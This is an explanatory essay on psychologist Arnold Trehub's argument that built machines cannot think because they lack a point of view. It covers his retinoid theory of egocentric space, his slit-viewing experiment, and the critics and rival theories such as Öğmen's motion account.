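# Arnold Trehub's argument that machines cannot think

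## Who was Arnold Trehub, and what did he claim about machines?

Arnold Trehub (1923–2017) was an American psychologist who argued that machines cannot think because they have no point of view on the things their symbols stand for. A computer rearranges symbols according to rules, and the people who look at the result decide what the symbols are about. Trehub made this argument in *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think* (2015), a three-sentence essay, after nearly forty years of work on a theory of how the human brain comes to have a point of view.

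Trehub entered an old dispute in the philosophy of mind. Thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. When someone thinks of Paris, the thought is about the city. The word "Paris" on a road sign is also about the city, but only because people use the word that way. Much of the dispute over thinking machines is about whether a computer is more like the thinker or the sign, and Trehub held that it is more like the sign.

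Arnold Trehub was a laboratory psychologist when he concluded that machines cannot think. According to Edge's biographical page *Arnold Trehub*, he earned his doctorate in clinical psychology at Boston University and worked for a year as a research psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to the reference entry *Trehub, Arnold*, he then coordinated research and directed the Psychology Research Laboratory at the Veterans Administration hospital in Leeds, a village in Northampton, Massachusetts, from 1954 to 1982, and was also an adjunct professor of psychology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 1972.

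His main work is *The Cognitive Brain*, published by MIT Press in 1991. In it he tried to specify, circuit by circuit, the neural machinery behind learning, mental imagery, object recognition, story understanding, planning and motivation. The abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also mentions a variety of computer simulations, which Trehub used to test whether his proposed circuits could perform the functions he assigned to them. So he did not object to using computers as research tools. The part of his theory relevant to machines is the retinoid system, a brain mechanism he proposed as the source of our sense of being at the centre of a surrounding space.

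Trehub died on 3 April 2017, before the large language models behind today's chatbots appeared. Any application of his argument to them is therefore an inference.

### The Edge question of 2015

Edge.org is an online magazine that grew out of the Reality Club, a group of scientists who met to ask each other the questions they were asking themselves (Digital Science, *Timo Hannay Answers The 2015 Edge Question*, 2015). Its publisher and editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked a large group of scientists, writers and technologists one question a year, posted their answers together, and later published them as a book. Trehub contributed regularly, sometimes very briefly. When Brockman asked for dangerous ideas, Trehub replied in three sentences that human biology both generates and limits all of science, so scientific knowledge is not open-ended (*Modern science is a product of biology*,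 2006).

The question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Brockman received 186 responses totaling 131,500 words, an average of about 700 words each. Trehub's response was about 70 words long.

In his preamble to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers can "really" think, refer or be conscious. Those discussions, he said, had led to new ones about how people should deal with the artificial intelligences that many now believed existed. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He also asked what such machines might want, whether they would expect civil rights, and what kind of government they would choose for us.

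Trehub addressed none of this and returned to the older debate. Of the three things Brockman listed, he took up the one that gets the least attention outside philosophy, whether a computer can refer.

Other contributors understood the word "think" differently. In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines* (2015), the physicist Haim Harari, a former president of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, thought it obvious that machines think in many ways, since they process things and make decisions. For Harari, the real question was whether they can think like people, to the point where an observer of the results could not tell which was which. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo warned against chauvinism in deciding what counts as thinking, and against reserving the word for what adult humans do. The neurobiologist Leo Chalupa was sceptical, like Trehub, but his doubt was about ability, since he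 did not expect machines to manage abstract thought.

Trehub did not predict what machines would be able to do. On his view, a machine could pass Harari's test and still not think, because none of the symbols it handled would stand for anything from the machine's own perspective. Impressive performance alone therefore does not refute him, whereas a sufficiently capable machine could refute a forecast like Chalupa's.

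### The argument

Trehub argues that machines cannot think because none of them has a point of view, which he describes as "a unique perspective on the worldly referents of its internal symbolic logic." He says that we, as "conscious cognitive observers", look at the output of a so-called thinking machine and provide our own referents for it. He grants that such machines have nonetheless been a great help to human thought.

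A referent is the thing in the world that a word or symbol stands for; the referent of "Fido" is a particular dog. Trehub presumably used "internal symbolic logic" to mean the rules by which a computer turns some symbols into others. "Point of view" here means a system's own perspective on the things its symbols refer to, not an opinion.

The parenthesis in the title also matters, because by "machines" Trehub meant only things that people build. He believed that conscious experience is the biological activity of the brain, and in the comments under *a new light on computation* (2012), on the blog Conscious Entities, he wondered why people resist the idea. So he thought that brains, which are machines in a loose sense of the word, do think.

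Spelled out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To think, a system must have symbols that refer to things in the world for the system itself.
2. Symbols refer to things for a system only if the system has a point of view on those things.
3. No humanly constructed artifact has a point of view. Human readers supply the referents of its output.
4. So no machine thinks.

The numbered steps are a reconstruction of Trehub's argument. He never states step 1 separately, but the argument needs it to connect the lack of a point of view to thinking. Whatever lacks a point of view lacks symbols that refer for it, and whatever lacks those does not think. The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

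Steps 1 and 2 are conceptual claims about what thinking is and what referring takes, so nobody could settle them by examining a computer. Step 3 is a claim about the artifacts people have built, and an engineer could in principle refute it by building one that has a point of view. If no existing machine has a point of view, it follows that no existing machine thinks. But to show that machines *cannot* think, as the title says, Trehub would need the stronger premise that no artifact could ever have a point of view, which he does not offer in the essay.

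A small program illustrates step 3 (the example is not Trehub's). The program stores a number, adds one when a signal arrives on one wire, subtracts one when a signal arrives on another, and prints FULL when the number reaches 40. At the entrance to a car park, drivers take the word to be about parking spaces. At the door of a small theatre, the audience takes it to be about seats. On a workbench, with two push-buttons on the wires, it is about nothing in particular. The program performs the same operations in all three places, and the people who read the display supply the connection to parking spaces or seats.

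A critic could reply that the wiring determines what the number refers to. The count at the car park goes up because cars drive in, and that may be enough to make it a count of cars even if nobody looks at the display. Some philosophers do explain reference by such causal links. Step 2, probably the most contestable of the four, commits Trehub to saying that a causal link is not enough and that the system must also have a perspective on the cars.

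The remark about readers in step 3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Readers supply referents for everything they read, even a letter from a friend who had her own referents in mind when she wrote it. Likewise, people could interpret a computer's output even if the computer also had a point of view. The step therefore depends on the assertion that no machine has a point of view, and Trehub gives no evidence for this in the essay.

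### What Trehub meant by a point of view

Trehub explained himself at greater length in the comment threads of the blog Conscious Entities, where he argued with its author and readers for years. There he used the word "subjectivity", which he defined under the post *Retinoid Consciousness* (2011) as "a locus of perspectival origin within a volumetric surround." By this definition, a creature has subjectivity if its brain represents the space around it and that space contains a fixed point that serves as "here". Everything else lies in some direction and at some distance from that point, as positions on a graph are measured from zero. Space represented this way, as left and right, up and down, near and far, is called egocentric space.

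In the same thread, he gave the example of hearing distant thunder. Someone facing west may experience the sound as coming from in front. If that person turns north, the thunder is off to the left. The storm has not moved in the physical world, but its place has changed in what Trehub called the phenomenal world, the world as a creature experiences it. He thought every experience has such a place, whether sharply defined or vague.

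Subjectivity in this sense does not require self-reflection. One commenter objected in 2012 that a person absorbed in a problem forgets about himself entirely, and so is conscious without being a subject. Trehub answered that such a person stops thinking *about* himself, in passing thoughts like "I want" and "I will", but still has the point of origin. He did not believe that consciousness and subjectivity ever occur separately.

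Trehub also distinguished having a point of view from sensing things. In an earlier thread on Conscious Entities (2011), he counted any sensing, detecting and classifying of a pattern as observation. He allowed that a light-sensitive device that switched on the house lights whenever the word ON appeared on a screen would be an observer, though not a conscious one. The word "conscious" therefore matters in the essay's phrase "conscious cognitive observers", because a camera and a program that recognises patterns would make a machine an observer in Trehub's sense without giving it a point of view.

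"Point of view" in the 2015 essay seems to mean subjectivity, although Trehub does not use that word there. If so, the essay depends on a premise he had stated three years earlier on Conscious Entities, in a dispute with a reader who maintained that a simulated brain would think: "Thinking about something in the world requires subjectivity." He also denied that the chess computer Deep Blue had been thinking about anything when it played Garry Kasparov. The quoted sentence covers both steps 1 and 2, but it is still an assertion. It gives no reason to change one's mind if one believes that a chess program does think about chess in its own way.

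### What the essay leaves out

Trehub defends neither of the two conceptual steps in the essay. He does not mention the retinoid system, the brain, or anything he had published. He also does not discuss danger or policy, although both featured heavily in Brockman's preamble. A machine that does not think in Trehub's sense might still do a great deal of harm, so his silence should not be taken as reassurance. He considers machines valuable, calling them "an extremely important adjunct to human thought". This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because a calculation can help the person who reads it even if it means nothing to the device that produced it.

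Any support for the argument must therefore come from his brain theory. PhilPeople lists a 2011 paper, "Evolution's Gift", in which Trehub proposed that the retinoid system is the evolutionary adaptation responsible for subjectivity and for our sense of being here in a three-dimensional world. If he was right, a particular kind of mechanism produces a point of view, and people could check step 3, which is otherwise a bare statement, by finding out whether a given machine contains that kind of mechanism.

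Trehub's two-page commentary from 2009 is more relevant to step 2. In it, he argued that no personal belief can exist without attachment to a core self, his name for the fixed point of origin in egocentric space. If thinking about the world involves having beliefs about it, then a system without such a point could not think, however well it handled its symbols. Trehub did not draw this connection in the essay, and it depends on his account of belief.

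In his answer to Brockman's 2005 annual question, *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Trehub (2005) named his own model of the brain. He said the model explained a large body of experimental and clinical findings and predicted many classical illusions, and that competing theories could not be proved either. He wrote "But I can't prove it" twice in the same paragraph. Ten years later, he did not qualify his conclusion about machines in this way.

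## How does the retinoid system produce a point of view?

People have no sense organ for the space around them. The eyes respond to light that lands on the retina, the skin to pressure, and the ears to vibrations that reach them. Yet we experience ourselves in the middle of a space that extends in every direction. Trehub thought a theory of consciousness had to explain this first. On Conscious Entities, he argued that a creature with perfect senses and a perfect memory of what they delivered would still represent events only where they stimulated its body, and would have no representation of the space around it.

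Trehub's answer was that the brain has a built-in model of the space around us. Evolution supplied a volume with a fixed centre, and the senses fill it. He defended this idea on the Brains Blog, a site about the philosophy and science of mind, where the philosopher Peter Carruthers had argued that conscious thinking always has a sensory component. Trehub replied that the sense of a surrounding space must come before any sensory content. A commenter named Charles compared an unfilled model to a bare canvas, which nobody would call a picture of a scene. Trehub answered that even the empty space is egocentric, and that sensory content is located in it relative to the self. He accepted the odd consequence that the most primitive conscious state is a bare sense of presence in a space.

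Trehub's inference that the brain's model of space is innate because no organ detects space is less secure than he made it sound. The brain can work out much that no single organ detects, such as distance from the small differences between the two eyes' images. A reader of Conscious Entities pointed out that children learn about space by moving around in it. Trehub could reply that nobody can learn where things are without already having a space to put them in, which is close to Kant's view of space. But that would leave open how much of the circuitry is in place at birth.

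### Sheets of neurons

The smallest part of the retinoid system is the autaptic neuron, which re-excites itself through a connection from its output back to its input. It therefore keeps firing for a short time after its input stops, so it acts as a very brief memory that something was there. Anatomists had seen these self-connections in rabbit cortex and named them autapses by 1972.

Trehub called a sheet of these neurons a retinoid if it has the same layout as the retina, so that neighbouring points in the image excite neighbouring neurons. A triangle on the retina produces a triangle of active neurons in the retinoid, which outlasts the image by a fraction of a second.

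Trehub called the period that the sheets cover the "extended present" and put it at about 250 milliseconds. In the comments under The Brains Blog's *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, a reader described walking down corridors with his eyes shut, opening them for an instant every couple of seconds. The shortest glimpses looked flat, but slightly longer ones had depth and seemed to have had it from the moment his eyes opened. Trehub's explanation was that what we see at any moment depends on the last 250 milliseconds or so of activity in the model, so depth that arrives late within that window is still part of the glimpse. The reader was reporting only his own experience, and Trehub did not test it.

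A single sheet is flat, so Trehub stacked several to represent depth. He called them Z-planes (Z is the usual letter for the third axis of a graph), and each one represents a different distance from the viewer. A cup on the desk excites neurons in a near plane, and a tree outside the window excites neurons in a far one. An active neuron's position within its plane represents the object's direction from the viewer.

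The model also has to cope with the movement of the eyes. Only the fovea, a small area in the middle of the retina, sees sharply, and it jumps from one part of a scene to another. Suppose someone looks at a cup straight ahead, then turns their eyes 20 degrees to the right to look at a lamp. Both images fall on the fovea, one after the other. If the brain simply copied each image into the model, the lamp would land on top of the cup. To avoid this, the brain has to add the direction of gaze to the position of the image on the retina:

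direction of the object = direction of gaze + offset of its image from the fovea

For the lamp, this gives 20 + 0 = 20 degrees to the right. The cup's image now falls 20 degrees to the left of the fovea, so the sum is 20 − 20 = 0, and the cup stays where it was. This arithmetic is only an illustration, but Trehub proposed circuits to make this kind of correction. In the abstract of his 2007 paper "Space, Self, and the Theater of Consciousness", quoted in Laetus in Praesens' *Strategic Challenge of Polysensorial Knowledge*, he described the result as an egocentric representation of an extended three-dimensional scene, assembled from separate foveal images.

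The other senses feed into the same space. According to Trehub, each sense has its own rough map, centred on the part of the body that serves it, and the brain has to line up these maps so that a bark and the dog that made it end up in the same place. The body also has its own region of the space, which is why we feel a stomach ache inside us.

Trehub described this system in terms of neurons and connections, without tying it to particular parts of the brain. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* (2015) criticises him for this, but accepts that a mechanism similar to his may turn flat retinal images into a three-dimensional space. It proposes that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, carries out the projection after extensive processing in the cortex.

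### The fixed centre and the moving focus

The retinoid system produces a point of view by locating things relative to the core self, which Trehub also wrote as "I!". In a thread on Conscious Entities, he described the core self as a cluster of neurons at the 0,0,0 coordinate of retinoid space. In this space, a lamp might be ahead of the core self, a little to the left and within reach. An architect's plan has no point of view, because it gives the lamp's position by its distance from the walls and is the same for everyone who reads it.

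The core self has no name, memories or character. Trehub distinguished it from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's "phenomenal self-model", which is a person's experienced picture of himself. Trehub argued that a brain must have a core self before it can construct that picture.

He also thought global workspace theory lacked the core self. On that theory, information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to many parts of the brain at once. Trehub agreed that retinoid space works as a global workspace. But he remarked that we would not consider a Google server centre conscious, although it is also a vast workspace, and said that it lacks subjectivity.

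The core self stays where it is while attention moves. Trehub explained attention with a second component, the heuristic self-locus. This is a movable focus of excitation that leaves the core self and travels through retinoid space, adding to the activity of the neurons it reaches. When someone keeps still and turns their attention from the cup to the lamp, the focus moves from one to the other while the origin stays in place. "Where Am I? Redux", a 2013 paper by Trehub, also uses the properties of the self-locus to explain experimental findings on out-of-body experiences.

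### Two flashed dots

Trehub's account of apparent motion shows how these parts work together. If a dot flashes on the left of a screen and another flashes on the right a moment later, people see a single dot move across, although nothing on the screen has moved. Psychologists call this the phi phenomenon. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson asked Trehub on The Brains Blog how the retinoid model would deal with it, and Trehub answered in four steps:

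1. The left dot flashes, and the heuristic self-locus moves to its position in retinoid space.
2. The left dot goes off. After a blank of about 30 to 200 milliseconds, the right dot flashes, and the heuristic self-locus moves towards it across the autaptic neurons in between.
3. Along the way, its excitation combines with what remains of the excitation from the left dot, producing a moving trace of heightened activity.
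4. The viewer sees motion because something really has moved, namely the trace in retinoid space.

Thomson had asked because the philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasized this effect in *Consciousness Explained*. In Dennett's version the dots have different colours, and the moving dot appears to change colour on the way. Dennett argued that there is no way to tell whether people experience the change or only misremember experiencing it. Trehub held that people do experience the motion, since it corresponds to a real event in the brain. He was less sure about the colour. When he tried the experiment with a green dot and a red one, he could not tell where the change took place, and he suspected that the original subjects had merely judged that it happened about halfway. Thomson thought this dismissal too casual, although he could not see the colour change himself. He complained that nobody had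 properly tested whether people can tell the illusion from a dot that really moves and changes colour.

The four steps also do not explain the order in which the viewer sees the events. The focus cannot move toward the right dot until that dot has flashed, because the brain does not know in advance where it will be. The trace therefore crosses the gap after the right dot has appeared, but the viewer sees the dot cross the gap and then arrive. Trehub might have appealed to the extended present, because a 200-millisecond blank fits within a 250-millisecond window, but he would still have needed to explain how the brain orders the events within that window.

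Trehub also used the moving focus to explain the flash-lag effect. When a disc is moving in a circle and another disc flashes beside it, the flashed disc seems to lag behind. He proposed that the heuristic self-locus runs slightly ahead of the moving disc and primes the neurons in its path, which shifts the moving disc's apparent position forward but not the flashed disc's. At higher speeds the focus runs further ahead, so the lag grows.

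Both explanations fit illusions that were already well known. The proposed mechanism could produce them, but other mechanisms might too. Trehub put more weight on an experiment with a figure moving behind a narrow slit, whose results he said the model had predicted.

### Learning, reasoning and motives

Retinoid space holds a scene for a fraction of a second, but it cannot recognise anything in the scene or store it in long-term memory. In *The Cognitive Brain*, Trehub assigned those functions to other circuits, and he held that all of these circuits work outside consciousness.

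Synaptic matrices learn, store and recognise patterns. When a dog walks into view, a matrix picks its shape out of the scene in retinoid space and classifies it. The matrix then sends an image back to the same position in the space. This loop runs continuously, adding what the matrices have learned to the scene.

Semantic networks handle propositions. They contain tokens, groups of neurons that stand for things, so that the "dog" token fires when a dog appears. Conscious Entities objected that people have an unlimited number of beliefs they have never put into words, such as that Julius Caesar never wore a top hat, and that no brain could store them all. Trehub replied that the brain stores only a limited number of propositions and that the networks infer the rest when a question comes up.

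Motives help determine which inferences matter. Trehub devoted a chapter to them, "Set Point and Motive: The Formation and Resolution of Goals", and gave the example of someone who meets a bear. Seeing the bear activates everything the person has learned about bears, all at once. The person may stay to admire its size at the zoo but run from it in a national park. The blog's author read the chapter and still could not see how the brain selects the relevant propositions without first examining the irrelevant ones.

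The output of all these circuits becomes conscious only when the brain projects it into retinoid space. A reader named Kar Lee tested this claim with an example. You have an appointment at five, glance at the clock, see that it is 4:48, and know at once that you will be late. Lee could find no location for that knowledge. Trehub answered that the unconscious circuits first draw the conclusion, which at that stage has no place in the phenomenal world. It becomes conscious when it enters retinoid space, for instance as inner speech that seems to be in the head. He thought this also explained why we become aware of our decisions slightly after the brain has made them.

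This division of labour seems to conflict with Trehub's argument about machines. He told Kar Lee that most of our thinking takes place unconsciously, in circuits that have no point of view of their own, yet he also maintained that thinking about the world requires subjectivity. He reconciled the two by making retinoid space a prerequisite. The unconscious circuits can do their kind of thinking, he claimed, only because the things we think about have a place in our phenomenal world. If so, the whole system must have a point of view, even if most of its parts do not. But Trehub offered little argument that the matrices and networks would stop thinking if they were cut off from the space, rather than continue to think without consciousness.

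### How a proposition becomes a belief

A person can have a proposition in mind without believing it. Most people who understand "I can read Sanskrit," for example, do not believe it of themselves. Trehub proposed that a proposition in a semantic network becomes a person's own belief when it has a synaptic link to I!, the token for the core self, so that I! fires along with it.

His example was a person who reads English and not Sanskrit. He considered two propositions, each followed by the comments "This is true" and "This is false":

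| Proposition | Linked to I!? | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| I can read English | Yes | That he can read English |
| This is true | Yes | That the statement about English is true |
| This is false | No | Does not believe that the statement about English is false |
| I can read Sanskrit | No | Does not believe that he can read Sanskrit |
| This is true | No | Does not believe that the statement about Sanskrit is true |
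| This is false | Yes | That the statement about Sanskrit is false |

The link marks a proposition as believed, whether or not it is true. Someone who wrongly thought he could read Sanskrit would have I! attached to the fourth proposition, and nothing in the wiring would show the mistake. Trehub said that people acquire such links in many ways, such as working something out, reading a book they trust or accepting a mentor's opinion.

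The blog's author did not see how a link could do this much. He wrote that he could flag sentences on a piece of paper in any way he liked and none of them would become a belief, because believing something requires meaning it, and nobody knows what meaning something consists in. Trehub answered that it consists in the link to I!, that this link can exist only in a brain, and that anyone who disagreed should suggest a more credible marker. Asking critics for a better marker does not answer the objection. The link might settle whose belief it is, but it does not explain why the "Sanskrit" token refers to Sanskrit, and reference is what Trehub denied to machines in 2015. He would have to explain reference through the rest of the system, using the matrices that connect tokens to things and the space in which those things are located.

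### Who watches the theatre?

Trehub called retinoid space a theatre of consciousness, knowing that Dennett had spent much of *Consciousness Explained* attacking the idea. If seeing a dog means having a pattern of a dog on an inner stage, it seems that someone inside the head must be watching the stage. That watcher would need a stage and a smaller watcher inside its own head, and so on without end. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski put this objection to Trehub on The Brains Blog, saying that nobody is there to watch the theatre.

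Trehub agreed that a watching self would be a fatal error. In his model, the self is the origin of the space, like zero on a number line, and does not observe anything. The synaptic matrices do the observing from outside the stage, in what he called the "audience". They detect and classify patterns without needing a little man inside them, much like the light-sensitive switch that he counted as an observer without consciousness. Trehub held that we have to experience a world before we can observe anything in it. He thought his critics had this order backwards because they assumed that we must observe the world before we can be conscious of it, which he called the "observer fallacy".

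Merker (2013) proposes a similar first-person origin. In Merker's account, the brain arranges its best estimate of its present circumstances around an origin that can never appear as part of the scene. Merker also suggests a location, the dorsal pulvinar, which lies between the cortex and a midbrain structure that helps control gaze.

Miłkowski objected that any watcher the theory leaves unexplained will start the regress, even if it is not a little man. If the origin is supposed to account for experience, he argued, Trehub had to explain in detail how it does so. Otherwise he was only naming a place and asserting that consciousness emerges there. Miłkowski considered the model a decent information-processing account of consciousness that kept almost nothing of the theatre.

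Trehub's answer stops the regress, because circuits can detect patterns without anyone inside them, but it does not explain why activity around an origin should be accompanied by experience. Trehub held that the neural activity and the experience are two aspects of a single underlying reality, a position known as dual-aspect monism, and he denied that the retinoid system produces experience as something additional. As a rule for research, he proposed that every conscious content has an analog in the physical state of the brain. For example, the seen motion of the dot corresponds to the moving trace.

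When a reader named Tom pressed him on why this particular structure should have an inner aspect, Trehub said that science "hits a brick wall", as physics does when it tries to explain why the fundamental forces exist. Tom did not accept the comparison. As far as anyone knows, the fundamental forces depend on nothing deeper, whereas consciousness seems to appear only where matter is organised in a certain way, so it is reasonable to ask what about that organisation produces it.

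## What evidence supports the retinoid system, and what counts against it?

Trehub wanted people to judge his theory by its predictions, as they judge other scientific theories. He thought one of his experiments was decisive, and he compared it to the double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves as both a wave and a particle. In his view, his experiment showed that consciousness also has two complementary sides, the activity of the retinoid system and the experience that goes with it.

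### The triangle behind the slit

The experiment uses an effect that Zöllner reported in 1862, now known as slit viewing or anorthoscopic perception. Trehub preferred the name "seeing more than is there", which he adapted from two psychologists, McCloskey and Watkins. As he described it on Conscious Entities, the subject sits in front of an opaque screen with a long, very narrow vertical slit. Directly behind the slit, a computer displays the outline of a triangle that is much wider than it is tall. The experiment then goes as follows:

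1. While the triangle is still, the subject looks at the centre of the slit and reports two tiny line segments, one above the other. These are the only parts of the outline that the slit exposes.
2. The subject turns a knob, and the triangle starts to move from side to side. The lower segment seems to stay where it is while the upper one moves up and down.
3. The subject gradually speeds up the motion. At about 2 cycles per second, when each sweep takes about 250 milliseconds, a complete triangle suddenly appears, moving sideways.
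4. At higher speeds, the base of this triangle looks shorter but its height stays the same. The experimenter asks the subject to make the base look equal to the height, and then changes the height of the hidden triangle. Subjects slow the motion down for a taller triangle and speed it up for a shorter one, so that base and height stay roughly equal.

Trehub gives no number of subjects, either there or in his account on The Brains Blog, and does not say how closely their settings matched. He suggested trying it at home by cutting a slit about 2 millimetres wide in a sheet of stiff poster board, drawing a figure about 18 millimetres wide on another sheet, and sliding the figure back and forth behind the slit more than twice a second.

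Trehub is not the only source for the basic effect. *Temporal integration characteristics of an image defined by binocular disparity cues* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a figure passing behind a slit looks shrunken when it moves quickly and cannot be seen whole when it moves slowly. Caplovitz (2021), in *On the Spatiotemporal Nature of Vision*, reports related observations from outside the laboratory and argues that the same mechanisms contribute a great deal to everyday sight.

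No more than a sliver of the triangle reaches the eye at any instant. To produce the whole figure, the visual system has to store the slivers briefly and lay them out side by side. Trehub concluded that the brain constructs representations of the outside world, and that the retinoid system can account for what we experience. Conscious Entities accepted that the experiment proves that the brain models space and that this modelling feeds into conscious experience, but denied that it shows that the modelling *is* consciousness.

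The threshold fits Trehub's theory rather well. If autaptic neurons hold a pattern for about a quarter of a second, the first sliver will still be active when the last one arrives only if the whole sweep takes no longer than that. But the slivers all fall on the same narrow strip of the retina, so something must also spread them out in the right order, or they would pile up on top of one another.

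### What spreads the slivers out?

Eye movements may explain why viewers see a whole figure through the slit. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that viewers' eyes follow the hidden figure, so that successive slivers land on neighbouring parts of the retina. On this hypothesis, called retinal painting, the eye receives a complete picture over a fraction of a second. Trehub told his subjects to keep looking at the centre of the slit, but he does not mention measuring their eye movements.

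Later research counts against retinal painting as a general explanation. Öğmen (2008), in *A theory of moving form perception*, reviewed studies in which experimenters measured eye movements or held the image steady on the retina. Retinal painting can make a shape visible, but people also see whole figures without it.

Öğmen and Herzog (2016), in *A New Conceptualization of Human Visual Sensory-Memory*, describe an especially useful test. Two triangles made of dots pass behind the slit, one above the other. The upper triangle moves left and the lower one moves right, both tip first. Both tips cross the slit at the same moment, then both middles, then both bases. Viewers correctly see the triangles pointing in opposite directions. If eye movements were spreading the shapes across the retina, they would spread both in the same direction, and viewers would see the triangles pointing the same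 way.

The result also refutes Parks's 1965 proposal that a memory records when each sliver arrives and converts the times into positions. Matching slivers of the two triangles arrive at the same times, so this memory would also produce two triangles pointing the same way.

Öğmen and Herzog conclude that the visual system first detects which way the fragments in the slit are moving, then uses that direction to arrange them. If the figure is moving right, for example, each later fragment goes to the left of the earlier ones.

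This account may also explain why the triangle shrinks. Roughly,

perceived width = perceived speed × time the figure takes to cross the slit

As an invented example, suppose an 18-millimetre figure crosses the slit in a quarter of a second, at 72 millimetres per second. If the visual system registers only 48 millimetres per second, the figure will look 12 millimetres wide. At double the speed, the crossing takes an eighth of a second, and if the perceived speed rises only to 72 millimetres per second, the perceived width falls to 9 millimetres. Öğmen attributes distortions of shape in slit viewing to errors in estimating velocity, and Öğmen and Herzog report data that support a prediction of this kind. Trehub's subjects could therefore have controlled the triangle's width by exploiting such errors.

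The main difficulty for Trehub is that this rival has no core self. In Öğmen's theory, the memory stores an object's shape by keeping its parts in their relative positions. But where different objects are stored in that memory has no spatial meaning, and the visual system recovers their positions in space through links to other maps that follow the layout of the retina. Retinoid space represents where everything is relative to a fixed origin, the core self, which is supposed to produce a point of view. If a theory without such an origin can explain slit viewing, then slit viewing is not good evidence for the origin.

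Brain imaging has not supplied that evidence either. Öğmen describes a study in which Yin and colleagues compared displays that produced the effect with distorted ones that did not. What people saw correlated with activity in an area that responds to whole objects and in one that responds to motion, but not with activity in the visual areas that follow the retina's layout. This counts against a literal reading of "retinoid", but it does not refute Trehub's theory, because his system corrects for eye movements and so does not simply copy the retina.

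None of this shows that the motion theory is right. Öğmen called the mechanisms of slit viewing "poorly understood" and his own assignment of them to brain areas highly speculative. Trehub could also have added a motion signal to his circuit, and his experiment would then be compatible with the retinoid system without favouring it over the motion theory.

### Other evidence

Trehub also claimed to have predicted a new illusion, in which a figure moving from side to side behind a triangular opening seems to swing like a pendulum hanging from the top of the triangle. Predicting an unknown effect is better evidence than explaining a familiar one. However, the opening is wider at the bottom, so the lower parts of the figure stay in view over a longer path than the upper parts. A theory without retinoids might predict the same illusion from that fact.

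The most striking clinical evidence comes from a 1978 study by Bisiach and Luzzati. A post in *The 'Explanatory Gap'*, a discussion on the PhilPapers forum, quotes Trehub's description of it. The patients had damage towards the back of the right side of the brain and neglected the left side of space. The researchers asked them to imagine standing in the main square in Milan, which they knew well, facing the cathedral. The patients described more details on their right and often omitted prominent features on their left. When they imagined facing away from the cathedral, they described the features they had just omitted and ignored the ones they had described.

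What the patients could report depended on which side of them it was on in the imagined square, so they had clearly not forgotten half of it. This is good evidence that the brain uses egocentric space in imagination as well as in perception. It supports Trehub against the view that we remember places only as maps with no viewpoint. But many mechanisms could represent left and right, and the study does not distinguish between them.

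In his 2013 paper on out-of-body experiences, Trehub also used the heuristic self-locus to explain why we see depth in flat perspective drawings and why we feel that we are the agents of our actions. The range of what this one mechanism might explain is impressive, but because the self-locus can move anywhere in retinoid space, it can accommodate many different results. To test the explanation, researchers would need to predict where the self-locus will go and what people will feel when it gets there.

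The computer simulations in *The Cognitive Brain* provide a different kind of support. A successful simulation shows that a circuit can do what it was designed to do, which rules out the complaint that the proposal is too vague to work, but it doesn't show that brains contain the circuit.

### Has anyone found a retinoid system?

Nobody appears to have identified a retinoid system in the brain. In 2011 a writer at Conscious Entities said he did not think research had confirmed the retinoid structure specifically, although it seemed fully consistent with what he knew of neurology. He noted that the brain's visual pathways preserve the layout of the retina to a remarkable degree. Trehub still called the system "putative" in 2013.

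Researchers have found two parts of the retinoid system, neurons that connect to themselves and sheets of neurons with the same layout as the retina. To confirm the theory, they would have to find these parts working together with the Z-planes, the correction for eye movements and the core self. Trehub did not assign the system to a particular part of the brain, so it is hard to say where a failed search would count against his theory.

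### Is the theory about consciousness or only perception?

Conscious Entities calls the retinoid system "not easily dismissed" as a theory of perception, but is much more doubtful of it as a theory of consciousness in general. Its first objection is that many thoughts have no location. For example, someone can think about an arbitrary dog without picturing one, and would have to make up a breed if asked. Someone can also wonder whether a little more inflation would be good for the economy without being aware of any place.

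Trehub replied that his critic was confusing what a thought is about with the experience of having it. Inflation has no location, but the words "inflation" and "economy" sound in a person's head as inner speech, and a graph may appear there as an image. He asked how anyone could know they were thinking about inflation without such words or images. Eric Thomson, the neuroscientist who had questioned Trehub about the two flashed dots, agreed that his own experience of thinking about the number 2 had a location, although the number did not.

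The distinction answers part of the objection. But as Kar Lee pointed out, people once believed that they thought with their hearts, and might then have placed their thoughts in their chests. If so, we may locate thoughts in our heads because we have learned about brains, not because we feel them there. Trehub's position also risks becoming true by definition. He held that any representation with no place relative to the core self is unconscious, so if someone reports a conscious thought with no location, he can say that the person overlooked its location or that the thought was not conscious. Without an independent test of whether a thought is conscious, the dispute rests on conflicting introspective reports.

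The second objection was that containing a model of something is not the same as being aware of it. Trehub agreed that a model alone is insufficient, and said that consciousness also requires the fixed origin. The critic doubted that the origin could make the difference, arguing that labelling one position in a model "me" should no more give neurons a sense of self than labelling it "Fred". He thought of himself as the source of his thoughts, and considered his location almost incidental.

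Trehub points out that explanations in physics also stop somewhere, which is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation. It is a weaker reply to the Fred example, which is about whether Trehub picked out the right feature. The best answer to that example would be evidence that experience disappears when the origin does, but none of the experiments above removes the origin.

The third objection was that the brain has no quick way to find the relevant propositions among those it stores, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the frame problem. The critic imagined a system that meets a bear and starts with "if x is a square, x has four sides." It infers that if the bear is a square, it has four sides, fewer than five sides, fewer than six, and so on. All these inferences mention the bear and none is useful, but the system has to rule them out without working through them,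 because it has to respond to the bear quickly.

Trehub replied that everything the person has learned about bears becomes active at once. That would save time, but it does not explain how the brain marks a proposition as relevant to bears.

Thomson suggested dropping the propositions, since the account of consciousness could stand without them. The critic thought this fair. Trehub agreed that consciousness does not require propositions, but he believed that the analysis of meaning does. Dropping them would therefore protect his theory of consciousness but leave a gap in his theory of thinking.

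### Merker's alternative

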